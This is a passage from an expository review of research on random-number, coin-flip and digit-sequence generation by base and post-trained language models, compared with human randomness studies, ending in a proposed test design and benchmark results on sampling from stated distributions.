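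Janus first blamed RLHF and named it in the post's title. Several sources then told Janus that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and the post now opens with a correction. In 2023, other researchers replied with tests of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and found that its answers did not collapse on 97. After readers corrected them, they also noted that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both came from a newer base model than davinci. Across four random-number prompts, the newer base model did not consistently have the highest entropy.

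The reply made it hard to single out RLHF as the cause. It was weaker evidence about post-training in general, because two of its four prompts imitated a Python session or a command line, and Janus had already found that a Python session evened out the answers. Both sides also relied on a few prompts and on models whose training OpenAI had only partly described. A better test would compare a base model with a model that researchers know was post-trained directly from it.

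### Counting repeated answers

West and Potts used such a family, Llama 3.1. They compared the base model with Meta's post-trained version and with three versions from Tulu 3, an openly documented training recipe. The first Tulu version had only supervised fine-tuning, the second also had DPO, and the third had the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning. All the models came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

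West and Potts asked each model for an integer chosen uniformly from 0 to 10 and repeated the request until they had 1,500 valid answers. Uniform choices would produce each of the 11 numbers about 136 times. They measured the departure from this with the chi-squared statistic, which squares the gap between the observed and expected count for each number, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results. The post-trained models scored roughly ten times as high as the base models, or higher. Meta's version was the least uniform and answered 7 most of the time. The Tulu version with only supervised fine-tuning was the closest to the base model.

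The base models also answered 7 most often, though by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference. Every 70-billion-parameter model, including the base model, gave less uniform answers than its smaller counterpart.

West and Potts tested whether a post-trained model behaves like a base model at a lower temperature. They raised the temperature of the smaller post-trained models until the entropy of their next token was at least as high as the base model's, but their valid answers were still less uniform than the base model's. Much of the added entropy came from tokens that were not valid numbers. Janus had seen something similar when asking text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?". Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the replies still followed the usual template until they turned into nonsense, which happened soon.

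Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, tried many more settings but only on post-trained models. He asked six models for a number from 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, in seven languages and at six temperatures, with 100 calls for each combination, or 75,600 calls. In the range from 1 to 10, GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 answered 7 about 80% of the time. To check whether 100 calls were enough for the range from 1 to 100, he repeated part of the experiment with 1,000. At a temperature of 0.8, GPT-4o-mini had given eight different numbers after 100 calls and only ten after 1,000.

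The models' choices varied with the language of the prompt. At a temperature of 2, Gemini 2.0 chose 7 in every English call but in only 34% of Japanese ones. Llama 3.1 favoured 8 in Chinese, where it is a lucky number, but it also favoured 8 in Russian, so culture doesn't fully explain the pattern.

One of the six models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before answering. It considered dice, coin flips, the digits of pi and the current time, and proposed up to about 40 numbers in a single call. It often settled on one number in its reasoning and then answered with a different one. In one case it invented a clock time of 3:14:23 PM and took the remainder of 23 divided by 5, which is 3, usually the most common choice between 1 and 5. Its answers were somewhat more varied than those of most of the other models but still far from uniform.

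In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for several kinds of random item, making 200 calls for each at a temperature of 1. They then repeated three of the requests and told the model not to give its favourite answer.

| Request to GPT-4o | Most frequent answer | Most frequent answer when the first is banned |
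|---|---|---|
| Integer from 1 to 10 | 7 (97%) | 3 (71%) |
| Integer from 1 to 100 | 42 (78%) | 37 (52%) |
| Letter from A to Z | G (47%) | K (16%) |
| Coin flip | heads (85%) | not tested |

GPT-4o never gave a banned answer, but for numbers it mostly switched to a new favourite, so a strong preference for 42 or 7 can't be the only cause of the narrowing. Banning G, however, left a much more even spread of letters. GPT-4o's random decimals between 0 and 1 were also too close together, with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.29 for a uniform distribution.

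Jang and colleagues also asked five other models for an integer from 1 to 100. The table's row for a fair choice gives approximate values for 200 truly random draws.

| Source of 200 answers from 1 to 100 | Most frequent answer | Its share | Different numbers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair choice | any | 3% | 87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
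| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |

Some of these models are much larger than the open ones that researchers usually study, so large models can also collapse when asked for a random number. GPT-5.4, however, spread its answers over most of the range. Jang and colleagues had no base versions to compare on this request, so it is unclear from the figures how much of the narrowing came from post-training.

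### Computing the probabilities instead of counting

Counting answers works well when a model gives 7 in 97% of calls, but it measures rare answers poorly. A number with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 calls. Ansari avoided this problem by calculating the probability of every possible answer. He used 18 families of open models and ranges from 1 to N, where N was 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100.

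Ansari's formula multiplies the probability of a number's tokens by the probability that the model then stops. Many models have separate tokens for "17" with and without a leading space, and either can begin a reply, so he added the results for both.

The stopping term can make a large difference. Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit and starts its reply with 1 in 60% of cases, but stops after that digit in only 5% of those cases. The probability of the answer "1" is then 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. Leaving out the stopping term would give 0.60, but most of that probability belongs to numbers such as 14 and 17. Ansari counted either an end-of-text token or a new line as a stop.

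The valid mass is the total probability of all the permitted numbers, which is the probability that the model replies with only a number in the range. Dividing each number's probability by the valid mass gives the distribution among valid answers. Sampling studies usually discard invalid replies without reporting how many there were, which can be very misleading. The base version of Mistral 7B had a distance from uniform of only 0.061 for numbers from 1 to 30, which would have made it the most uniform model in the study. But its valid mass was 0.027, so this even spread described less than 3% of its replies.

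Ansari excluded any model with a valid mass below 0.10. This removed the Mistral pair and one pair from Google's Gemma 2 family, leaving 15 pairs in which both the base and the post-trained model gave usable answers. As a check, he sampled 5,000 replies from one small model. About 14% were valid, and the most common number, 15, made up 58.7% of the valid answers, close to its calculated probability of 57.9%. He did this for only one model and one setting, so the check tests the program more than it tests every model's results.

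### What changed in the 15 pairs

All 15 post-trained models chose numbers from 1 to 30 less uniformly than their base versions did. The increase in distance from uniform ranged from 0.115 for SmolLM2 1.7B to 0.831 for Gemma 3 4B, with a median of 0.482.

Ansari also reports how far each model's entropy falls short of the maximum, ln 30. If this shortfall is D, the effective number of answers is 30 × exp(−D). For the base version of Gemma 3 4B, D is 0.051 nats, which gives 30 × 0.950 = 28.5 answers. After post-training, D is 3.398 nats and the effective number is 1.0. The table applies the same conversion to seven of the pairs.

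| Model | Distance from uniform, base → post-trained | Effective number of answers (out of 30) | Favourite number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 → 0.966 | 28.5 → 1.0 | 5 → 17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.196 → 0.946 | 26.2 → 1.1 | 15 → 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 → 0.960 | 16.8 → 1.0 | 17 → 15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.110 → 0.784 | 28.9 → 4.4 | 22 → 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 → 0.623 | 28.8 → 6.5 | 25 → 14 |
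| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 → 0.520 | 29.1 → 13.4 | 19 → 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 → 0.260 | 28.3 → 24.4 | 17 → 17 |

Across all 15 pairs, the median effective number of answers falls from 26.2 in the base models to 6.4 in the post-trained models. Six of the post-trained models, all from Google or Alibaba (the developer of Qwen), have fewer than two effective answers. SmolLM2 keeps most of its variety, so a model can learn to follow instructions without collapsing to a few answers on this task.

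If post-training were equally likely to make a model more or less uniform, all 15 pairs would change in the same direction about once in 16,000 times. That figure overstates the evidence, as Ansari acknowledges, because models from one developer tend to share data and methods. Eight of the 15 pairs are versions of Qwen. Counting each of the five developers once would raise the chance to 1 in 16. The size of most of the changes is stronger evidence than their shared direction.

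The most likely number stayed the same after post-training in only three of the 15 models. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B gave 17 a probability of 0.178, more than any other number. After post-training, the number 15 had a probability of 0.993 and 17 had almost none. Across the 15 models, the probability of 17 rose in ten and fell in five. Ansari concludes that post-training narrows the distribution but does not determine in advance which number will become most likely.

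That conclusion fits the larger ranges better than the small ones. Most of the post-trained models appear twice in his counts, once with the first word of the reply filled in and once without, giving 33 cases in total. From 1 to 10, the favourite was 7 in 28 of the 33 cases and in 11 of the 16 base models. From 1 to 5, it was 3 in 30 of the 33 cases and in 13 of the 16 base models. In these ranges, most models already favour the same number before post-training, as West and Potts found with 7. Models agree much less from 1 to 100. The most common favourite was 42 among post-trained models, in 13 of the 33 cases, and 50 among base models, in only four of the 16.

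The narrowing doesn't depend much on the range. The largest possible distance from uniform is 1 − 1/N, which is 0.80 for five numbers and 0.99 for a hundred. Across all ranges, the median distance was 74% to 85% of this maximum for post-trained models and 20% to 24% for base models.

### How much of the collapse comes from sampling settings

These probabilities are the model's own, at a temperature of 1 with no truncation. To measure the effect of truncation, Ansari recalculated them with top-p sampling at 0.95. For numbers from 1 to 30, this moved the distributions further from uniform by a median of 0.035 and by 0.082 at most. The median effect of post-training was 0.482, nearly 14 times as large. Truncation therefore accounts for only a small part of the collapse that users see.

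The one large exception was Qwen3 0.6B at a temperature of 0.7, where top-p sampling raised the probability of the favourite from 0.58 to 0.80 and left only five of the 30 numbers possible. On a second computer, which rounded differently, the favourite's probability rose to 0.68 and 11 numbers remained possible. Top-p sampling either keeps a token or removes it, so a tiny rounding difference near the cut-off can determine whether a number is available. At low temperatures, rounding can also determine which of two nearly tied numbers gets almost all the probability. Even so, the two computers agreed on the favourite in 96% of comparisons.

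### How far the paired comparison reaches

Ansari tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters. West and Potts found the same effect at 70 billion, but the largest commercial models have no public base version to test. Ansari also switched off the reasoning that Qwen3 models normally write before they answer, so his results may not apply to those models in ordinary use.

He used one main English prompt, and a model's favourite number can be very sensitive to wording. When he supplied the first word of the reply, Qwen3 1.7B gave 15 with a probability of 0.993. Without that word, the model still strongly favoured one number, but it was 12, with a probability of 0.807. A statement such as "this model's random number is 15" is therefore only true of a particular prompt.

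The difference in prompts between base and post-trained models is a more serious concern. Ansari showed the base models two sample questions with different answers, 4 and 9, which might have suggested that he wanted variety. The post-trained models had no such hint. However, West and Potts gave their Llama base models a short instruction without sample answers, and those models still spread their answers much more evenly than the post-trained ones. The difference in prompts could change the size of the effect in Ansari's results, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

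### How closely the choices resemble people's

Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people who want to seem spontaneous rule out the ends of the range, the middle, even numbers and multiples of 3, which leaves 7. Ansari tested models for these habits and also for avoidance of round numbers, which is not part of Kubovy and Psotka's account. The table gives his medians for the range from 1 to 100. A value of 1 in any row means no preference.

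| Choice | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1, relative to the average number from 2 to 99 | 0.36 | below 0.001 |
| The number 100, relative to the same average | 0.41 | below 0.001 |
| Multiples of 10 (except 100), relative to their fair share | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5, relative to their fair share | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Odd numbers relative to even ones, after adjustments | 1.16 | 2.09 |

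The clearest similarity between models and people is that both avoid the endpoints. Base models already do this, and post-trained models do it more strongly than people. In Kubovy and Psotka's study, 2.2% of respondents chose 1, about a fifth of the share expected if every number were equally likely. When choosing from 1 to 10, the base models in Ansari's sample picked 1 about 0.41 times as often as the average number from 2 to 9, while the post-trained models picked it less than 0.0001 times as often. Some models outside that sample favored 1. DeepSeek V3.2 chose it more often than any other number in Jang and colleagues' test, and Gemini 2.0 preferred it when Coronado-Blázquez asked in Japanese for a number from 1 to 5.

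Ansari's base models choose round numbers about as often as other numbers, and only the post-trained models avoid them. He says this habit does not appear in the human research he cites, but that research deals mostly with single digits. Coronado-Blázquez mentions an informal survey by the YouTube channel Veritasium, which asked about 200,000 people for a number from 1 to 100 and found that multiples of 10 were the least popular choices. The channel's viewers are not a representative sample, but the survey suggests that people avoid round numbers too.

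A preference for odd numbers is harder to measure, because a model that avoids multiples of 10 or always answers 17 will appear to have one. Ansari therefore removed the endpoints, the multiples of 5 and each model's most common answer before comparing odd with even. In the range 1 to 100, 27 of the 33 post-trained cases still leaned towards odd numbers. In the ranges 1 to 20 and 1 to 30, only 21 did, which could easily happen by chance.

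He found that the models hardly avoided the middle of the range. When choosing from 1 to 5, they usually favoured 3, the middle number. For larger ranges, he took the number nearest the middle that isn't a multiple of 5 and ranked its probability against those of the other candidates. Its rank fell slightly below the halfway point only for post-trained models choosing from 1 to 100, where it was at the 41st percentile.

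Whether models avoid multiples of 3 is still an open question. Post-trained models seem to favor primes, but the only non-primes between 2 and 29 that are neither even nor multiples of 5 are 9, 21 and 27. All three are multiples of 3, so favoring primes would look the same as avoiding multiples of 3.

Coronado-Blázquez attributes the models' habits to the human text in their training data. He notes that numbers in ordinary documents begin with 1 more often than with any other digit, so a model that repeated common numbers would often answer 1. Since models rarely do, he thinks they have learned how people answer when asked for a random number. This plausibly explains which numbers models prefer, but not why they prefer them so strongly, because base models learn from the same kind of text and have much weaker preferences. Human answers in the post-training data might explain the difference,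 but Ansari could not check this for any of his models.

Models and people differ most in how strongly they prefer 7. In Kubovy and Psotka's pooled data, 28.4% of people chose 7, whereas GPT-4o chose it 97% of the time and three of Coronado-Blázquez's models chose it about 80% of the time. The people were asked for the first number from 0 to 9 that came to mind, and the models for a random number from 1 to 10. Wording can matter a lot in such studies, though YouGov's respondents, who simply wrote down a number from 1 to 10, chose 7 only slightly more often than Kubovy and Psotka's participants, at 33%.

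A crowd contains people with different favourites, so it may be fairer to treat each of Ansari's 33 post-trained cases as one respondent who gives a single favourite. By that count, 85% choose 7 from the range 1 to 10, still about three times the human share. Base models seem much closer to the crowd in how uneven their choices are overall. Their median distance from uniform in this range was 0.190, compared with 0.736 for post-trained models. For Kubovy and Psotka's respondents, the share of sevens alone implies a distance of at least 0.184.

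## Random sequences written by models

Asking a model for a single number can reveal a favourite, but habits such as avoiding repeats or counting upwards show only when it writes many numbers in one answer and can see what it has already written. This is also the closest match to the series task that psychologists give volunteers. Models use the available numbers much more evenly in such lists than in independent calls, but much of that evenness comes from avoiding numbers already on the list, which a random process doesn't do.

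### Ten numbers in one answer

After their single-number test, West and Potts asked the same Llama 3.1 models for ten random integers from 0 to 10 in one reply. They discarded lists that were too short or contained anything outside the range. They then calculated chi-squared from how often each model used each of the 11 numbers, with a lower value meaning more even use.

| Llama 3.1 version | Chi-squared, 8 billion parameters | Chi-squared, 70 billion parameters | Most common number of repeats in a list |
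|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 | 29.2 | 3 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | 52.3 | 21.8 | 0 |
| Tulu, with DPO | 100.8 | 22.9 | 0 |
| Tulu, full recipe | 129.1 | 18.3 | 0 |
| Meta's post-trained version | 115.1 | 43.6 | 0 |

Among the smaller models, the base model was by far the most even. Among the larger ones, three of the four post-trained versions were more even than the base model, and the one trained with the full Tulu recipe was the most even. On this score alone, post-training seems to have made most of the larger models better at producing random sequences.

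The most common number of repeats in a list was three for truly random lists and for both base models, but zero for every post-trained model. By chance, any particular number is missing from a list of ten with probability (10/11)^10, or 0.386, so a list contains on average 11 × (1 − 0.386) = 6.8 different numbers and 3.2 repeats. A random list has no repeats with probability 11!/11^10 = 0.0015, or about once in 650 lists.

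Avoiding repeats lowers chi-squared. Suppose each list a model writes contains ten of the eleven possible numbers, with no repeats and the missing number chosen at random. Each list then adds one to ten of the eleven counts, and chi-squared averages about 1. A perfect random generator averages 10, so the model would seem more random than the generator. West and Potts also compared the number of repeats with the number expected by chance. The base model came closest, followed by the version with only supervised fine-tuning and then the others. The model trained with the full Tulu recipe, which ranked first among the larger models for evenness, was in this last group.

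Evenness can still be informative if researchers measure it within each list and compare it with random lists of the same length. A list of ten different numbers has a redundancy (R) of 4, while a list with three repeats has an R of at least 21. The post-trained models' lists are therefore suspiciously even, as people's first 20 digits were in Angelike and Musch's study, but pooling the lists hides this evenness.

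West and Potts also plotted how often each number appeared at each of the ten positions. The base models and the versions with only supervised fine-tuning showed little pattern. In the other three versions, the numbers depended strongly on the position, so lists from separate calls must have resembled each other. Neither the overall counts nor the number of repeats would reveal this loss of stochastic diversity.

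### Coin flips compared with people's

Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, gave the coin-flip version of the series task to six post-trained models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. They sent each prompt, "Flip 20 coins" or "Flip 20 fair coins", in a new conversation, at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. They then split the replies into overlapping sequences of eight flips to match published data on people. The table shows the first-flip results at temperature 1.

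| Measure | Fair coin | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series that begin with heads | 50% | about 80% | 81% to 100% |
| Flips that differ from the one before | 50% | about 60% | about 71% for most |
| Squared error when predicting the next flip | 0.25 | just above 0.24 | 0.149 for Llama 3, 0.248 for Llama 3.1 |

The models make the same main errors as people, usually to a greater degree. In eight flips, a fair coin switches sides 3.5 times on average. People switch about 4.2 times, and most of the models switch about five times, even at high temperatures. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4 often just alternated heads and tails. The models also balanced heads and tails too evenly, wrote too few long runs and almost never produced three heads in a row.

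The last row comes from a regression that predicts the eighth flip from the seven before it. For a fair coin, the best prediction is always 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. Llama 3's error was 0.149, so its earlier flips accounted for about 40% of the variation in the next one. Llama 3.1's flips were slightly harder to predict than people's. However, the paper's two lists of models give different identifiers for Llama 3.1, and one of them is for a version of Llama 3, so the difference between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 needs checking.

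GPT-3.5's sequences seemed the most humanlike in their irregularity, with occasional long runs. However, 78% of its replies at a temperature of 1 contained no usable sequence, so this finding describes only a minority of its replies.

The wording of the instructions affects the preference for heads on the first flip differently in models and people. People begin with heads 87% of the time when the instructions mention heads first and 67% when they mention tails first. At a temperature of 1.5, the effect was reversed in Qwen, which began with heads 47% of the time when heads came first in the instructions and 91% when tails did, and in Llama 3, where the figures were 50% and 80%. A model's bias can therefore have the same direction as people's but a different cause.

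Llama 3 also began 638 of its 655 series with heads, tails, heads, heads, an opening a fair coin would produce about 41 times. At a temperature of 1.5, it still began 82% of series this way. This fixed opening resembles the position-dependent lists in West and Potts's experiment.

#### Where the alternation comes from

Van Koevering and Kleinberg looked for simple explanations of the excess alternation. If models were reciting memorised series, they should be able to continue their own. But when given the first four or ten flips of an earlier series, the models matched the rest of it at about half the positions, the rate expected by chance. The researchers also searched about two million documents and found fewer than 20 series of ten or more flips. In six large collections of training text, the letter H was followed by another H 62% to 81% of the time, mostly in computer code, so the models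 can't be copying simple letter frequencies.

The output format strongly affected how often the models alternated. When Llama 3 8B separated its flips with spaces, 65% of them differed from the one before. When it wrote them as an unbroken string, only 38% did, below the 50% expected by chance. The task description also had an effect. Alternation was highest when the prompt asked for 20 patients to be assigned at random to treatment or control, reaching 80% in Llama 3.1. Anyone who knew the last patient's group could then guess the next one correctly four times out of five, which random assignment is meant to prevent.

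None of these six models was a base model, so the study can't show whether post-training causes the alternation. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, compared several generations of OpenAI models, collecting 200 series of 50 flips at each of 13 requested probabilities of tails. They compared the results with a simple model of a person who remembers only the last few flips and tries to keep them balanced:

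P(tails) = 2p − t, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here p is the requested probability of tails and t is the share of tails among the last w flips. If p is 0.5 and four of the last five flips were tails, the next flip has a 0.2 probability of being tails. With w set to 5, this rule matched text-davinci-003 better than a fair coin did, because the model avoided long runs. The model also repeated long stretches of flips across replies more often than the rule predicts.

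The later model GPT-4 avoided long runs less strongly than text-davinci-003, and the original ChatGPT model showed no clear avoidance. The results also depended on the exact probability requested. When Bigelow and colleagues asked for a 50% chance of tails, most series from text-davinci-003 and later models alternated between heads and tails, but this did not happen at 49% or 51%.

Bigelow and colleagues suggest two ways post-training could produce such series. It might make models avoid repetition in general, or it might help them use a skill they had already learned from human-made random series in their training text. West and Potts's results fit both ideas, since their base models repeated numbers about as often as chance predicts and the post-trained versions did not. Researchers could separate the two by checking whether the same post-training also reduces repetition in tasks unrelated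 to randomness.

### Ten thousand series of digits

A small early test used a task closer to the psychologists' digit series. In *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, Harrison (2024) asked ChatGPT-3.5, at its default settings, for 10,000 series of the digits 0 to 9 and compared them with published results from 37 people. The people had stopped whenever they wished, so her prompts varied the requested length to imitate them. The average series had 308 digits.

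| Pairs of neighbouring digits | Random series | People | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same digit twice | 10% | 7.6% | 0.1% |
| One step up, such as 4-5 | 9% | 15.4% | 6.3% |
| One step down, such as 5-4 | 9% | 16.9% | 7.8% |

In a random series of 300 digits, about 30 repeat the one before. At the observed rates, a person would produce about 23 such repeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 would produce only one repeat in every three series. Harrison concluded that the model avoided repetitive and sequential patterns more effectively than people. This is fair for counting strings, where the model was closer to chance than people were. But a random series should contain repeats, and the model's repeat rate was about four times as far from chance as people's.

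The model used each digit almost equally often, with shares between 9.9% and 10.3%. When GPT-4o was asked for a number from 1 to 10 in independent calls, it answered 7 97% of the time. These are different models, but West and Potts found the same contrast within single models. A model can make nearly the same first choice every time and still spread its choices evenly when its earlier choices are in its context.

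### Which indices suit which task

Independent calls have no access to each other's outputs, so the order in which a researcher records them carries no information, and only measures of how evenly the model uses the items apply. If a researcher listed GPT-4o's answers in order, 94% of neighbouring pairs would be repeats (0.97 × 0.97). This follows entirely from the model's preference for 7, so it isn't evidence of a tendency to repeat, which would be the reverse of the human habit of avoiding repeats. The phi index would correctly be near zero because it allows for how often each item occurs.

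| Question | Suitable measures | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model favour some items? | R, entropy, distance from uniform | Independent calls or a series |
| Does it avoid items it has just used? | Phi, repetition gap, coupon score | A series |
| Does one item help to predict the next? | RNG index, null-score quotient, adjacency, turning points, runs | A series |
| Do separate answers resemble each other? | C1 and C2, same-author test, entropy at each position | Many series from independent calls |

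The last question comes closest to stochastic diversity, and Neuringer's C1 and C2 address it directly. A shared preference for 7 would raise these scores even if the order differed from one series to the next, so researchers should compare them with the scores after shuffling each series. If the original series are more alike than the shuffled ones, the model is repeating an order as well as favouring the same number.

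Researchers could also adapt the same-author test that Schulz and colleagues used on people to check whether sequences from two calls to one model are more alike than sequences from different models. Perfect random generators would score 50%, and models that each repeated their own fixed list would score close to 100%.

Some experiments fall between independent calls and a single list. In one of Gu and colleagues' prompts, the model saw its earlier draws before making each new one. A summary of its reasoning mentions calling an "internal pseudo-random number generator", and the model then answered 7. Indices of order apply to these draws because each can depend on earlier ones.

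Tests of randomness also apply to games, although an opponent's moves can influence a player's choices too. West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors, with the earlier rounds included in the prompt. The opponent was a program that could see the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. A perfectly random player would, on average, win as often as it lost. The larger base model's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 15 percentage points, compared with 21 to 50 points for the post-trained versions. The post-trained versions were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

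### A full test of base and post-trained models

Towse and Neil's factor analysis separated four properties of sequences: even use of the options, short repetitions, habitual strings and long repetitions. Experiments on models have measured only some of these. West and Potts compared base and post-trained models but measured only evenness, repeats and position. Harrison suggested that future work use the coupon score, the RNG index, the null-score quotient and the turning point index. Searches of arXiv and PubMed turn up no study that runs the full set of measures on a base model and its post-trained version.

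Such a test would cost little to run. The best format is probably a series of 200 digits from 1 to 9, separated by spaces. This matches the data from Angelike and Musch's 830 participants and avoids the number 10, which begins with the same character as 1. In Harrison's test, ChatGPT-3.5 generally stopped by about 341 digits even when she requested more, so a series of 200 should be feasible. Researchers should report how many replies contain fewer than 200 digits and score only the first 200 digits of the rest.

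The Llama 3.1 family would suit this test because its Tulu versions add one training stage at a time. Every model should run at a temperature of 1 without truncation, with any reasoning mode off or tested separately. Two hundred independent runs per model and prompt would produce 40,000 digits for each combination. Researchers could then repeat Angelike and Musch's test of whether an index can distinguish a model's series from random ones. With 200 series of each kind, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

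The test needs two controls. Random series of the same length show what each index would be by chance. Shuffled copies of the model's own series keep its preferences for certain digits but destroy the order, so any difference between the series and its copies must come from the order. In their later study, Angelike and Musch made 20 shuffled copies for each participant. If a model writes 7 most of the time, comparison with random series would show too many repeats, and comparison with shuffled copies would show whether there are more than its preference for 7 would produce.

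For a human comparison, the researchers should run the same program on the original human series instead of copying averages from other papers, because R depends on the length of the series. A random series of 200 digits would have an R of about 1, and a random series of 80 about 2.3. In one experiment in *Manipulating attentional load in sequence learning through random number generation*, participants produced about 80 digits per block while doing another task, with an average R of 3.4. Most of that apparent unevenness comes from the shorter length.

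#### Prompts for the two kinds of model

The prompts are the hardest part to match between base and post-trained models. Ansari gave base models two sample questions with answers. Such samples would be riskier in a list task, because Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that models given the start of a series copied its statistics, such as how often heads followed tails. A sample list invented by a person could therefore teach the base model human habits. A better prompt would imitate the heading of a published table of random digits, with either no sample or a newly generated random one for each run. The post-trained models should receive this text and, separately, an ordinary request, to distinguish the effect of the prompt from that of training.

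A third prompt could require unpredictability without mentioning randomness, for example by setting up a game. *Instruction effects on randomness in sequence generation* (Guseva, Bogler and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that people may produce better random series when the task only implies the need for randomness. If this also holds for post-trained models, part of their poor performance may come from how they respond to the word "random".

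#### What the results could show

Post-training could raise R by strengthening a preference for certain digits, or lower it by strengthening the avoidance of repeats, and the two effects could cancel out. Phi and the coupon score would show repeat avoidance even in a series with a normal R, and C1 would show whether separate runs had become more alike. West and Potts's results suggest that post-trained models would have strongly negative phi values, low coupon scores and similar openings from run to run. It is harder to guess whether they would also count up and down more than base models, since ChatGPT-3.5 did so less often than expected by chance.

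Towse and Neil point out that a test can only detect departures from randomness, so a model that passes every test is not necessarily random. For example, a model could recite the digits of pi and pass most of the tests on a single series, and only a comparison between runs would show that it writes the same digits each time.

### What the indices mean for a model that can reread its answer

Psychologists often interpret these indices as signs of limited mental capacity. For example, people use more neighbouring digits when they have to answer faster. *An architecturally constrained model of random number generation* attributes this to limits on how quickly people can carry out executive processes, the mental functions that control and monitor other thinking. A language model has no comparable time pressure, because it runs the same layers for each token however quickly the user wants a reply.

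Models also have far better access to their earlier answers than people do. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports that models repeated lists of up to 50 digits almost perfectly, whereas people manage about seven on average. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that models can look back at the items in the text, so such tests measure how models use that text rather than what psychologists call working memory.

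A high adjacency score therefore can't mean that a model's working memory is overloaded, as it might for a person. Repetition avoidance needs a different interpretation too. Warren and colleagues partly excuse the human habit because people see and remember only short stretches of random events. The five-flip rule that partly fits text-davinci-003 is based on the same idea, but that model could read all of its earlier flips. If it relied mainly on the last five, it must have learned to do so.

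The indices still describe the series correctly, and comparing a base model with its post-trained version avoids much of the problem of interpreting them. Both models have the same network design and can reread their answers equally well, so memory capacity can't explain a difference in their scores, which leaves training and the prompt as the possible explanations.

Rereading can also cause failures that the human tests were not designed to find. Bigelow and colleagues showed a GPT-3.5 model a series that kept repeating heads, tails, tails. At first it continued with random-looking flips, but after enough repetitions it copied the pattern almost every time. When they asked the original ChatGPT model for flips with a high probability of tails, most of its series ended in an unbroken run of tails. An average over 200 digits could miss a switch like this if it came late, so the proposed test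 should also score the first and last 50 digits separately.

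## Sampling from a stated distribution, and attempts at repair

When a user asks for a random number, the model has to infer that they want an even spread. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by stating the distribution, for example by asking for one flip of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Post-trained models usually fail this test too, even when they can write down the requested probabilities correctly. Attempts to fix the failure help show what causes it.

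### Two broad tests

Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models on 15 distributions, including a biased coin, the bell curve, and skewed and heavy-tailed distributions. For each distribution, each model wrote 1,000 numbers in one reply and, separately, one number in each of 1,000 independent calls. A perfect sampler would pass their statistical test about 99% of the time. In the single replies, the median model passed for one of the 15 distributions (7%), and the best, GPT-4o, passed for six. With independent calls, ten models passed for none, and the eleventh passed only for the biased coin.

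The coin had a 70% chance of giving 1 and otherwise gave 0. In independent calls, the share of ones from six models was off by 0.31 or 0.32. A model that always answered 1 would be off by about 0.3, so these models gave the more likely outcome almost every time.

Models also failed to follow stated distributions in more practical tasks. Zhao and colleagues told models to write medical quiz questions with the correct answer spread evenly among A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put it at C in 54.6% of questions and at A in 4.5%. In the task about people in coats, Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green, although the prompt specified seven equally common colours. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people, although the target was 20%.

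Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UNPREDICTABENCH*, collected 448 problems based on 40 distributions. Some problems name the distribution, and others describe a situation or show a computer program whose output is random. The model answers each problem in 100 independent calls, at a temperature of 1 and usually with reasoning off. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares its answers with 10,000 correctly drawn values. The test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

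D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of the model's answers that are no larger than x, and G(x) is the same share for the correct values. The benchmark's score, KS@N, is the percentage of problems for which N answers from the model give a p-value of at least 0.0001.

This threshold is lenient. By the standard formula, a set of 100 answers passes if D is below about 0.22. A model that always chose the likelier side of an 80/20 coin would have a D of 0.2 and pass. With 1,000 answers the limit would be about 0.07, so a score means little unless the number of answers is also reported. For problems that ask the model to shuffle a list, the benchmark checks only which item comes first.

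| Model | KS@20 | KS@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 77.2% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.2% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.5% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 58.6% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.0% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.8% | 4.7% |

No model reached 40% at N = 100 in this main test, whereas a random number generator scores 100%. Qwen3.5 2B, which is small enough to run on a home computer, beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Published results on tasks like these seem to cover only models from mid-2026 or earlier, and later models may do better or worse.

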